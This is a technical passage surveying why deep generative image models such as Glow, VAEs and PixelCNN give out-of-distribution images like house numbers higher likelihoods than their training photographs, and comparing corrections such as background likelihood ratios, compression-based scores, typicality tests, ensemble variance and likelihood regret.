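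$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{ELBO}] = -H(Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy term is therefore unchanged. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) also notes that a test set with lower entropy can have a higher ELBO than the training set. The extra term may help detection if the encoder is less accurate on unfamiliar images, but it must outweigh the difference in entropy.

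The code-length interpretation also applies to the full ELBO. In bits-back coding, the method Townsend and colleagues use, the sender uses other data waiting to be sent to pick a code *z* from the encoder's Gaussian, then stores the image given the code and the code itself. The receiver can recover the bits that picked the code, so they are not wasted. The expected net length equals the negative ELBO, where the reconstruction term accounts for the image given the code and the penalty accounts for the code. On grayscale MNIST, their VAE had a negative ELBO of 1.39 bits per dimension and the actual compressed size was 1.41, compared with 2.79 for PNG. Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*, identify the encoder's inaccuracy, the last term in the equation above, as the method's extra length over the ideal code length.

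Reconstruction loss is only part of the code length, because it leaves out the bits needed to store the code, but it can have the same bias. In the normal example, suppose an autoencoder stores 100 of the 3,072 numbers and fills in the rest with their mean, 0. No linear autoencoder with a code of that size can do better on these inliers. Its squared error averages 2,972 for inliers but only 743 for OOD inputs, so it ranks them backwards, as the likelihood does. Halving an image's contrast divides this autoencoder's error by four. A nonlinear VAE may not follow that rule exactly, but low-contrast and smooth images have less detail for it to get wrong. A Bernoulli decoder also adds the bias toward black and white pixels.

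The penalty on the code provides separate evidence, but it may be less useful with the usual prior. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a two-dimensional plot of the codes from a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The codes for clothing and for MNIST digits were clearly separate, but random samples from the prior were much harder to tell apart from the digits' codes. The penalty compares an image's code with the prior, not with the codes of real inliers, so it can miss a difference between the codes.

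## Whether the model or the likelihood score is at fault

The normal distribution example in the previous section shows that a perfect model can give OOD data a higher likelihood than inliers. Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would also do this with photographs and house numbers. Some blame the fitted models, which are far from perfect, and expect better ones to rank the datasets correctly. Others argue that density is the wrong quantity to measure, however well a model estimates it.

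### How small an error is enough

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the inversion to misestimation, meaning that the model's density differs from the true density. They question the assumption behind typicality tests that the OOD data we care about can lie where the true density is high.

Their position is most convincing when OOD images lie entirely outside the support of the inlier distribution, the set of inputs it can produce. A perfect model would then give those images zero density, so a model that gives them high density is wrong.

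The error can be tiny, though. If a model draws from the true CIFAR-10 distribution except that one time in a million it draws a house number, its average log-likelihood on photographs is only about 0.000001 nats below that of a perfect model, a difference too small to measure. The model gives each house number a log-likelihood 20 bits lower than a perfect model of house numbers alone would. But house numbers are more compressible than photographs by about 4,300 bits per image, according to the Glow results reported earlier, so the model would still give them a much higher likelihood than photographs. Misestimation can explain the inversion, but this example gives little reason to expect ordinary improvements in training to remove it.

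*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) considers a larger error, a model with the wrong form. Suppose inliers form two narrow clusters, at −1 and 1, and we fit a single normal distribution. The best fit has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are almost no inliers. Researchers often choose between models by their likelihood on held-out inliers, which does not test the density where there are no inliers.

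### Flows that predict pixels from their neighbors

These arguments do not explain why the errors favor house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the reason in the architecture of flows. A model that put all its density on the training images would have the highest possible training likelihood, but it would reject even new inliers. Every other model places some probability elsewhere, and infinitely many distributions have the same training likelihood but place that probability differently. Which of these distributions a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the assumptions built into its architecture and training.

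RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and transforms the rest:

$$y = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\, e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A neural network computes the shift *t* and the scale *s*. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the *s* values, so a large scale raises it unless the output becomes too large to be likely under the Gaussian. The output stays small only if $-t$ is close to $x_{\text{change}}$, so the network has to predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. If its typical error is $\sigma$, the best scale is $s = -\ln\sigma$, and halving the error adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for each hidden value. A layer that transforms half of a small color image has 1,536 such values, so the total gain is about 1,065 nats.

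The usual mask hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each one from its immediate neighbors. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP with two coupling layers on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. It predicted the hidden pixels well even though its training data contained no digits. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other flat areas, where copying a neighbor is enough to predict a pixel.

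They then replaced the checkerboard with masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image. In a three-layer flow, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. The second and third layers reproduced their hidden halves almost perfectly, for digits as well as clothes. A network trained only on clothes cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom. The second layer could reproduce the top half because the first had encoded information about it in the bottom half. The flow had learned a way of passing images through its layers that works for images in general.

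In another experiment, they trained flows explicitly to separate two datasets, and the flows gave one a high likelihood and the other a low one. The architecture can therefore make this distinction, but ordinary training does not produce it. Giving the networks that compute *s* and *t* a narrower bottleneck also improved the detection of digits by flows trained on Fashion-MNIST.

Convolutional networks process small patches of neighboring pixels, and Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) likewise blame the features these networks learn from any collection of natural images. They found that fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, can improve detection in some settings, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026).

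This is good evidence about how flows assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images, but coupling layers cannot be the whole cause. VAEs and PixelCNN have no coupling layers and still show the inversion, as does the multivariate normal distribution that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10. Neighboring pixels in photographs also really are similar, so a perfect density would reflect that similarity too.

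### The wrong prior

In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) blame the standard Gaussian prior. Fashion-MNIST contains distinct kinds of object, such as shoes and bags, so its images probably form separate clusters. A flow is continuous and invertible, so it cannot split the Gaussian's single connected region into separate pieces. Some density must remain between the clusters, and OOD inputs may fall there.

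A flow trained on two clusters of points in the plane gave points halfway between the clusters an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of inliers. With a prior made of two Gaussians, one for each cluster, the value for the points in between fell to −40.11.

For images, they assigned each class to its own Gaussian before training. The next table shows the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, so higher values mean that the model finds digits less likely:

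| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | One Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | One Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers | Two Gaussians | 2,822 | 2,680 |

Two Gaussians make digits much less likely. But the single-class rows count against the explanation. One class should form something close to one cluster, yet digits remain far more likely in those rows than with two Gaussians.

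The size of the improvement suggests another reason for it. In Glow, the two Gaussians are 100 standard deviations apart along one coordinate, so an image that lands halfway between them loses 50²/2 = 1,250 nats of log-likelihood, close to the actual improvement of 1,308. The class labels make the flow separate trousers from sneakers along this coordinate, and digits apparently fit neither group, so the score is more like a classifier's than a better density estimate.

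The method also worked poorly on varied images. For CIFAR-10, it required restricting training to one cluster of similar images from each of two classes, and even then the effect on Glow was small.

### Poor optimization

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, argue that the inversion is mainly an optimization problem. They first checked whether the datasets overlap. A flat plane completely separated Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a plane misclassified about 18% and 15% of the images, respectively, but a network with only three hidden units correctly classified 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of SVHN images. They conclude that overlap cannot explain the inversion.

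That conclusion doesn't rule out a fault in the likelihood score. In the previous section's example with normal distributions, the true density ranks the two groups backwards, even though squared length separates them almost perfectly. A classifier trained on both datasets can find differences that density alone does not reveal.

Their experiments with a change of axes are more informative. They trained several models on Fashion-MNIST and tested them on MNIST. MAF and BNAF are flows that use fully connected networks, and MAF-5 and MAF-10 contain five and ten transformations. The columns give AUROC values for the original pixels, for the same data expressed along rotated axes, and for only the first 100 of the 784 rotated coordinates:

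| Model | Original pixels | Rotated axes | First 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate normal | 0.865 | – | 0.958 (restricted version) |
| MAF-5 | 0.918 | 0.843 | 0.978 |
| MAF-10 | 0.735 | 0.862 | 0.978 |
| BNAF | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.991 |

A rotation doesn't stretch or squeeze space, so the true density of every image stays the same. BNAF's rise from 0.50 to 0.83 must therefore come from a change in the fitted model. The gain came despite a worse fit to the inliers, as the average log-likelihood of the Fashion-MNIST test images fell from 1,906 to 1,406.

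Just and Ghosal also compared the likelihoods of images sampled from a model with those of its training images. If the model matches the data, the two sets of likelihoods should have the same distribution. Samples from PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, had much higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, which is a clear sign that the model fit the data poorly.

Just and Ghosal's results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are harder to accept. Every model had an AUROC of 1.0, including a multivariate normal, for which Wang and colleagues measured 0.02. Fitting a normal distribution requires only a mean and a covariance matrix, so optimization can hardly explain the difference. Just and Ghosal report an average log-likelihood under this model of about −199,300 for SVHN and 5,060 for CIFAR-10. A gap that large may mean that the two datasets were scaled differently or had their pixels in a different order.

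### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that low density would be an unreliable criterion even with a perfect model, because density depends on how we choose to represent the data.

Let inliers be numbers between 0 and 1 with density $p(x) = 2x$. The density is 0.4 at *x* = 0.2 and 1.6 at *x* = 0.8, so 0.2 looks more suspicious. Now record each number as $y = x^4$. No information is lost, since one can always recover *x*. The new density is the old one divided by the stretching factor:

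$$p(y) = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}$$

In the second representation, the density is 12.5 for the input *x* = 0.2 and 0.78 for *x* = 0.8, so the ranking has reversed. Both densities are exactly right for their own coordinates, but a low-density rule with a 4% false-alarm rate flags inputs with *x* below 0.2 in the first representation and above 0.98 in the second.

Li and colleagues connect this to the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, the optimal score from the first section. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. They add that $p_{\text{in}}$ alone generally gives no information about the ratio.

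The coordinate argument has two limits. First, a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves zero density at zero, so if OOD inputs lie entirely outside the inlier support, a perfect density model detects them in every representation. Second, the argument applies only to densities. PixelCNN also shows the inversion, even though it assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values and relabeling those values does not change their probabilities. The argument therefore proves that density does not guarantee OOD detection, but it does not explain why house numbers in particular receive such high likelihoods.

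### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that fits both positions, attributing the inversion to regions that have very high density under the model but contain a negligible share of its probability. They identify these regions using local intrinsic dimension (LID), roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image without the density dropping sharply.

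A model of 100-dimensional data could place its probability in two regions, A and B, where B represents simpler images. Around A, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in 50 directions and 0.01 in the other 50. Around B, the standard deviation is 1 in only 40 directions and 0.01 in the other 60. If both regions held the same probability, B's peak density would be $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ times A's, because B is a hundred times thinner in ten more directions. Even if B held only one ten-billionth of A's probability, its peak density would still be $10^{10}$ times higher. The model would then practically never generate an image from B, even though it assigns the highest likelihood to images there. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) distinguishes the two regions, since it is about 50 in A and 40 in B.

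Kamkari and colleagues' detector thresholds both likelihood and local intrinsic dimension (LID), so it can flag an image with high likelihood but low LID. Kim and colleagues quote dataset-wide estimates that are consistent with the idea. One method puts the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at 26 and SVHN at 19, and another puts them at 11 and 7. But these are averages over real datasets, and they do not show how a fitted model's density behaves around a single image.

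This account doesn't settle whether the model or the likelihood score is at fault. If the true distribution of photographs never includes house numbers, the small probability that the model assigns to B is an estimation error, which the density magnifies enormously. If the distribution occasionally includes them, a perfect model would also assign some probability to B.

### Better densities that detect less

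If imperfect estimation were the main problem, detection should improve as models fit inliers better. Li and colleagues tested this in several ways.

In a one-dimensional example, inliers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only its mean $\mu$ can change. When $\mu = 0$, the model fits the inliers perfectly, and using low likelihood to detect OOD inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving $\mu$ far below zero makes the fit much worse but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value, because likelihood then falls as *x* grows. This works only because the OOD inputs tend to lie above the inliers. If their mean were −2, the poorly fitted model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the correct one would still reach 0.855. The example shows that the best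 detector depends on the OOD distribution, but not that a poorly fitted model is generally better.

Li and colleagues next modeled the internal features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes for ImageNet images, using one Gaussian per class. They gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. As they did so, the model fitted inliers worse, but OOD detection steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA. The flows that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as OOD.

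Finally, they tested a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, using its training loss (the error in predicting the noise) as the score. It failed badly at detecting OOD images, so a model that generates convincing images isn't necessarily good at OOD detection.

These results give reason to doubt that raising the likelihood of inliers will improve detection. But every model tested on real data was imperfect, so the results do not show how well a perfect density model of photographs would detect outliers. A defender of likelihood can also reply that average likelihood on inliers is barely affected by a model's errors on other inputs, as the one-in-a-million model illustrates.

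### Why tables of data rarely show the inversion

Kim and colleagues asked whether the inversion also occurs in tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements. They tested a simple flow and 13 other methods on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, against 0.836 for the next best method. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on one dataset, *yeast* (0.465), but so did those of eight other methods, so the dataset is difficult in general.

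The researchers formally define the inversion by two conditions: most rival methods must beat the flow, and the smallest of their leads must be substantial. None of the 47 datasets meets both. The second condition is very strict, since a single rival with a narrow lead is enough to disqualify a dataset. On *yeast*, the smallest lead was 0.0002. It is more persuasive that only one of the 47 datasets meets the first condition, and that no rival led the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset. However, the researchers chose each method's settings by average AUROC over these same datasets, which requires labeled anomalies.

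Their first explanation is that tabular data have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. When inliers have higher entropy than OOD data, small differences in likelihood add up over the dimensions. In the previous section's Gaussian example, where OOD inputs have half the standard deviation of inliers, the AUROC is 0.30 with one dimension, 0.02 with ten and practically zero with 3,072.

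To test this on images, Kim and colleagues converted them into roughly independent components and trained RealNVP flows with fully connected networks on different numbers of these (AUROC values):

| Trained on, tested on | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
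| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Using fewer dimensions weakens the inversion but does not remove it. The table is also evidence against the claim that local pixel structure is the whole cause. House-number images still score as inliers even though the components are no longer laid out as an image and the networks have no built-in bias toward neighboring inputs.

The second explanation concerns correlation between features. Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features, which gives a low ratio when features are strongly correlated. The ratio was at most 0.02 for four image datasets and between 0.39 and 0.81 for the four tabular datasets they list as examples. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. That percentage is hard to interpret without the same figure for the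 19 tabular datasets on which the flow did rank first or second.

The study has evidence for both views. Tabular data offer flows less to exploit than correlated pixels do, which fits the view that the model is at fault. A control experiment also supports that view. When the researchers tried to separate two normal distributions with different means but equal entropy, the AUROC approached 0.5 as dimensions were added, and the effect depended on the network's activation function, which is part of the model and not of the true density. The dimension results support blaming the score, because they are what the entropy identity predicts for a perfect model. The study also limits what follows from Le Lan and Dinh's argument, since tabular densities depend on coordinates just as image densities do, yet the usual coordinates worked well in practice.

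### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether a perfect density would be enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and the literature is inconsistent about who claims what. Kim and Yoon list Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath among those who showed that the inversion can occur with a perfect model, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute it to misestimation in their abstract. Some models certainly do misestimate the density, because Nalisnick and colleagues found that typicality tests on the same dataset pair gave drastically different results with different generative models, which cannot all have the true density.

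A direct test would use a model's own samples as inliers. If we draw images from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Glow's density is exactly right for them, apart from numerical error. If Glow still gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own samples, then the likelihood score can fail on a realistic image distribution even when the density is correct. Critics could reply that Glow's samples are not photographs and that its support includes every possible image.

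If the supports of inliers and OOD data are disjoint, a perfect density separates them, so any failure to do so must come from the model. If the supports overlap even slightly, a perfect model can still assign higher likelihoods to OOD data than to inliers. Real datasets rarely have disjoint supports. Just and Ghosal found that one of their flows gave the digit 1 a much higher likelihood than other digits, apparently because a 1 resembles a pair of trousers. Adding Gaussian noise of any strength, as in a simple model of a camera sensor, makes the supports overlap everywhere.

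If a search of photographs gathered in the same way as CIFAR-10 found images that would pass as SVHN house numbers, it would prove that the two distributions overlap. But finding none in a million photographs would show only that their share is probably below three in a million, and a share of one in a million would be enough for a perfect model to rank house numbers as more likely. No realistic search could therefore establish that the supports are disjoint, and calling the inversion an estimation error rests partly on the assumption that they are.

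The third disagreement is about whether "OOD" has a meaning before we say where the other inputs come from. *GradPCA* (2025) defines an OOD input as one outside the inlier support, so the ideal detector is the same wherever the OOD inputs come from. Li and colleagues instead define the task through the ratio of two densities, so the task is incomplete until someone specifies the second density. Both sides accept that assumptions are unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath and *GradPCA* each prove that no detector can guarantee better results than chance against every possible OOD distribution, because once a detector is fixed, one can choose a distribution that falls mostly in the region it accepts.

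Experiments cannot determine which definition to use, but they can measure the drawbacks of each. One could build one detector from inliers alone and another from inliers plus a stated alternative distribution, then test both on OOD datasets that were not used to build either. If the second detector performs better only when the test data resemble its stated alternative, then stating an alternative is useful mainly to people who know what outliers to expect. In likelihood ratios, one of the corrections in the next section, a second model supplies the alternative.

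## Corrections to the likelihood score, and where each one fails

The optimal score is $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and a model trained on inliers estimates only the denominator. Some corrections use a second model for the numerator. Others keep the single model and use other evidence from it, such as an unusually high likelihood or a latent code that fits the image badly. All formulas below give higher values to more suspicious inputs, so some have the opposite sign to the published versions.

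### Comparing with a background model

The likelihood ratio was developed for a problem in medicine, identifying bacteria by their DNA. By one estimate, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier trained on known classes has to reject many of its inputs. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model on sequences from known classes, but its likelihood separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of DNA letters that are G or C, a general property that ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria.

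They call such properties background. In images, the empty area around a digit is an example. To remove its influence, they compare two models:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{main}}(x)$$

1. Train the main model on the inliers.
2. Make corrupted copies of the inliers by replacing each letter or pixel value, with a probability of 10% to 20%, by a random different one.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the corrupted copies.
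4. Compute both log-likelihoods for a new input and subtract.

Corruption destroys the patterns specific to the inliers but largely preserves their background. If both models have learned the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

The entropy identity gives another reason to expect an improvement. The OOD data's entropy appears in the average log-likelihood under both models, so it drops out of the difference:

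$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{main}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{background}})$$

Simplicity alone doesn't raise a dataset's score. But the score is useful only if the background model fits OOD inputs relatively well, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

The ratio raised the AUROC on bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues also report large gains over raw likelihood on images. The method requires training a second model and choosing the corruption rate. They chose the rate with a separate OOD dataset, such as grayscale CIFAR-10 images when the final test used SVHN. For bacteria, they tuned on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on later ones. Users without OOD data can tune on simulated examples.

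The ratio can fail badly when the inliers are simple. Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 0.087 for the ratio with a ResFlow trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, a pair that raw likelihood separates well.

### Subtracting the compressed size

A general-purpose image compressor can replace the background model. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) first tested how closely likelihood follows image complexity, measured by compressed file size. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 across all their datasets, whichever compressor they used. It was below −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. They note that ranking images by file size alone would detect OOD inputs about as well or as poorly as ranking them by likelihood.

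A controlled experiment supports the connection between simplicity and high likelihood. Images of uniform noise were averaged over pixel blocks of increasing size, then enlarged to their original dimensions. The images became simpler as the blocks grew, until each was a single flat color. The likelihood Glow assigned them rose at every step, although none resembled its training photographs.

Their correction subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension:

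$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d} - L(x)$$

The score is an image's negative log-likelihood in bits under a generative model trained as usual, minus the image's size in bits after compression with PNG, JPEG 2000 or FLIF. This is also a likelihood ratio, because a file of *B* bits corresponds to a model that gives the image a probability of $2^{-B}$. The compressor needs no training, and the only setting to tune is the choice of compressor.

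Here is an example with invented numbers, all in bits per dimension:

| Image | Generative model | Compressor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier photograph | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2.0 |
| Simple OOD image | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Noisy OOD image | 5.9 | 8.0 | −2.1 |

Before the correction, the simple image scores as the least suspicious and the noisy image as the most. The correction correctly moves the simple image above the inlier, because the model encodes it in barely fewer bits than the compressor does. But it also moves the noisy image below the inlier. The model uses 2.4 more bits for the noisy image than for the inlier, while the compressor uses 2.5 more, so subtracting the file size leaves the noisy image 0.1 bits below the inlier.

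Serrà and colleagues suggest that one could flag every image with a score above 0, which means that the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model does. In the example, this rule would flag nothing, but a threshold of −1.5 set on validation inliers would catch the simple image.

On real images, the correction raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The corrected AUROC was 1.000 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and constant images, and 0.863 on CelebA, but only 0.736 on CIFAR-100 and 0.716 on Tiny ImageNet. These values are somewhat optimistic because the inlier scores came from training images. With CIFAR-10 test images as the "OOD" set, the AUROC was 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5. Part of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from the difference between training images and new ones.

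The correction also removes differences in complexity that help detect outliers. Xiao and colleagues trained Glow on the simpler dataset of each standard pair, a setting where raw likelihood works almost perfectly. With the correction, the AUROC was only 0.633 for a model trained on MNIST and tested against Fashion-MNIST, and 0.518 for one trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity also strongly affects the parts of a diffusion model's ELBO that come from low noise levels. It proposes a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio for these models and reports results comparable to those of other leading detectors based on generative models.

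### Flagging unusually high likelihoods

A two-sided threshold needs no second model or compressor. If inliers nearly always have likelihoods within a certain range, a likelihood above that range is as suspicious as one below it. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues applies this idea to a batch of *M* inputs and flags the batch if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(-\log p(x_m)\big) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

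Here $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of inliers, which estimates their entropy, and $\epsilon$ is, for instance, the 95th percentile of the left-hand side over many batches of validation inliers. For a single input, $M = 1$.

Recall the invented detector from the section on thresholds, with inlier scores that are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One OOD dataset has the same spread but a mean of −1.4, and the other has a mean of 3.29. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rates are:

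| Rule | OOD mean −1.4 | OOD mean 3.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag high scores | 0.1% | 95% |
| Flag low scores | 40% | Almost 0% |
| Flag both, single inputs | 29% | 91% |
| Flag both, batches of 4 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Flag both, batches of 10 | 99% | Almost 100% |

For single inputs, the two-sided rule detects slightly fewer OOD inputs on each side than a one-sided rule would, but it covers both sides. It works much better on batches because averaging reduces random variation. The average of ten inlier scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the acceptable range shrinks from ±1.96 to ±0.62, while the OOD mean stays at −1.4.

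That advantage depends on every input in the batch coming from the same distribution. If a batch contains nine inliers and one input from the first OOD dataset, the rule flags the batch about 7% of the time, barely more often than it flags a batch of ten inliers. So a batch test is suitable for detecting that a camera has started to produce different images, but not for detecting a single strange image.

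Nalisnick and colleagues report that their test detects the OOD data in several of the cases where raw likelihood fails. But averaging cannot help if the OOD images have the same average likelihood as the inliers. A two-sided rule can even make detection worse. Kim and Yoon found that it lowered the AUROC from 0.635 to 0.363 for a ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, so the likelihoods of CelebA faces tended to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images were.

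A variant for flows checks whether the transformed image *z* lies near the Gaussian's typical distance from the center, using the score $\big|\,\|z\| - \sqrt d\,\big|$. Osada and colleagues point out that the five-number vector $(\sqrt5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has exactly the expected length, although its first value alone should be suspicious. They found the same problem in images altered slightly to fool a classifier. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for one such attack was 0.511. When they split each transformed image into parts of 2,688 and 384 numbers, both parts differed from those of inliers, but the differences canceled in the total length.

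The probabilistic-circuit method of Bhumika K and colleagues (2026) avoids some of this cancellation by using many likelihoods instead of one. A circuit contains smaller distributions over subsets of the variables. The method computes each input's likelihood under a selection of these distributions, averages the likelihoods over a batch, and measures how far the averages are from those expected for inliers. The expected averages and an approximate threshold can be calculated from the circuit, without validation data. On tabular data and MNIST, the method improved on tests that use only the overall likelihood. It applies to batches of discrete data, and it cannot detect a change that leaves all the selected averages the same.

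### Disagreement among several models

Another approach looks for inputs on which separately trained models disagree. Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed it in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), whose title refers to the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. In the form that Ren and colleagues tested, the score is

$$S(x) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

One correction is to train several generative models from different random starts, compute each model's log-likelihood for the input, and use the variance of these values minus their mean as the outlier score. Averaging five Glow models did not stop house-number images from scoring as more likely than in-distribution images, so any improvement has to come from the variance.

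The result also depends on the units of the log-likelihood. Suppose several models give a photograph log-likelihoods with a mean of −7,400 nats and a standard deviation of 20, and a house number a mean of −5,100 and a standard deviation of 60. The scores, variance minus mean, are 400 + 7,400 = 7,800 for the photograph and 3,600 + 5,100 = 8,700 for the house number, so the house number correctly ranks as more suspicious. Dividing every log-likelihood by the 3,072 dimensions first changes the means to −2.41 and −1.66 and shrinks the variances almost to zero. The photograph then ranks as more suspicious, as it did without the correction.

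Training several models takes most of the compute. Osada and colleagues tested the score on Glow, with mixed results. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, the AUROC was 1.000 on noise and 0.779 on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.504 on CelebA. With Tiny ImageNet as inliers, it was only 0.119 on CelebA. If models of the same design share a bias, they can assign similar likelihoods to unfamiliar images, so the variance term adds little.

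### How much a better code would help

Likelihood regret is designed for VAEs. It measures how much the ELBO improves when one searches for the best code for a particular image instead of accepting the encoder's first answer. Xiao and colleagues define it as

$$S(x) = \max_{q}\,\text{ELBO}(x; q) - \text{ELBO}(x; q_{\text{encoder}})$$

where *q* is the Gaussian over codes and the decoder stays fixed.

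1. Run the trained VAE on the input and estimate its log-likelihood.
2. Adjust the encoder for this input alone, using 100 small steps that raise the ELBO. Alternatively, adjust only the mean and variance of the Gaussian, using 300 steps.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder and subtract the first estimate.
4. Restore the original encoder before scoring the next input.

The definition explains why simple images lose most of their advantage. Since the decoder doesn't change, the log-likelihood $\log p(x)$ is the same in both ELBO values and cancels. This leaves the two KL divergences from the model's true distribution over codes, $p(z \mid x)$:

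$$S(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_{\text{encoder}}\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_{\text{best}}\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big]$$

The remainder is the encoder's avoidable error. An encoder trained on photographs hasn't been trained on house numbers, so it should produce worse codes for them, even if the decoder can rebuild them well.

The decoder has to stay fixed because a VAE can adapt it to almost any single image. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted both the encoder and the decoder, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell to 0.195. The score still worked reasonably well when they changed the size of the VAE or the weight on the code penalty, but its AUROC dropped to 0.79 for the largest CIFAR-10 model, which had overfitted. An overfitted encoder makes larger errors on new inliers, which raises their regret as well.

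The search makes the score slow. Xiao and colleagues report less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as their log-likelihood estimate takes. Liu and Zeng (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, measured 1.2 images per second for regret on their hardware, compared with 269 for a plain VAE score. Regret also did poorly in their tests on larger images. For CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels, it had an average AUROC of 0.877 across four OOD datasets, while the plain score had 0.952. They suspect that larger images need a longer search.

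### The corrections on the same VAEs

Xiao and colleagues compared several corrections using the VAEs whose raw likelihoods ranked house numbers and digits as inliers. The last column is the combination of reconstruction loss and Mahalanobis distance from the section on reconstruction. All values are AUROCs:

| Trained on, tested on | Regret | Background ratio | PNG correction | JPEG 2000 correction | Reconstruction and Mahalanobis |
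|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.875 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.279 |
| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 0.691 | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.315 | 0.527 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.714 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.576 |
| CIFAR-10, constant images | 0.974 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.431 |
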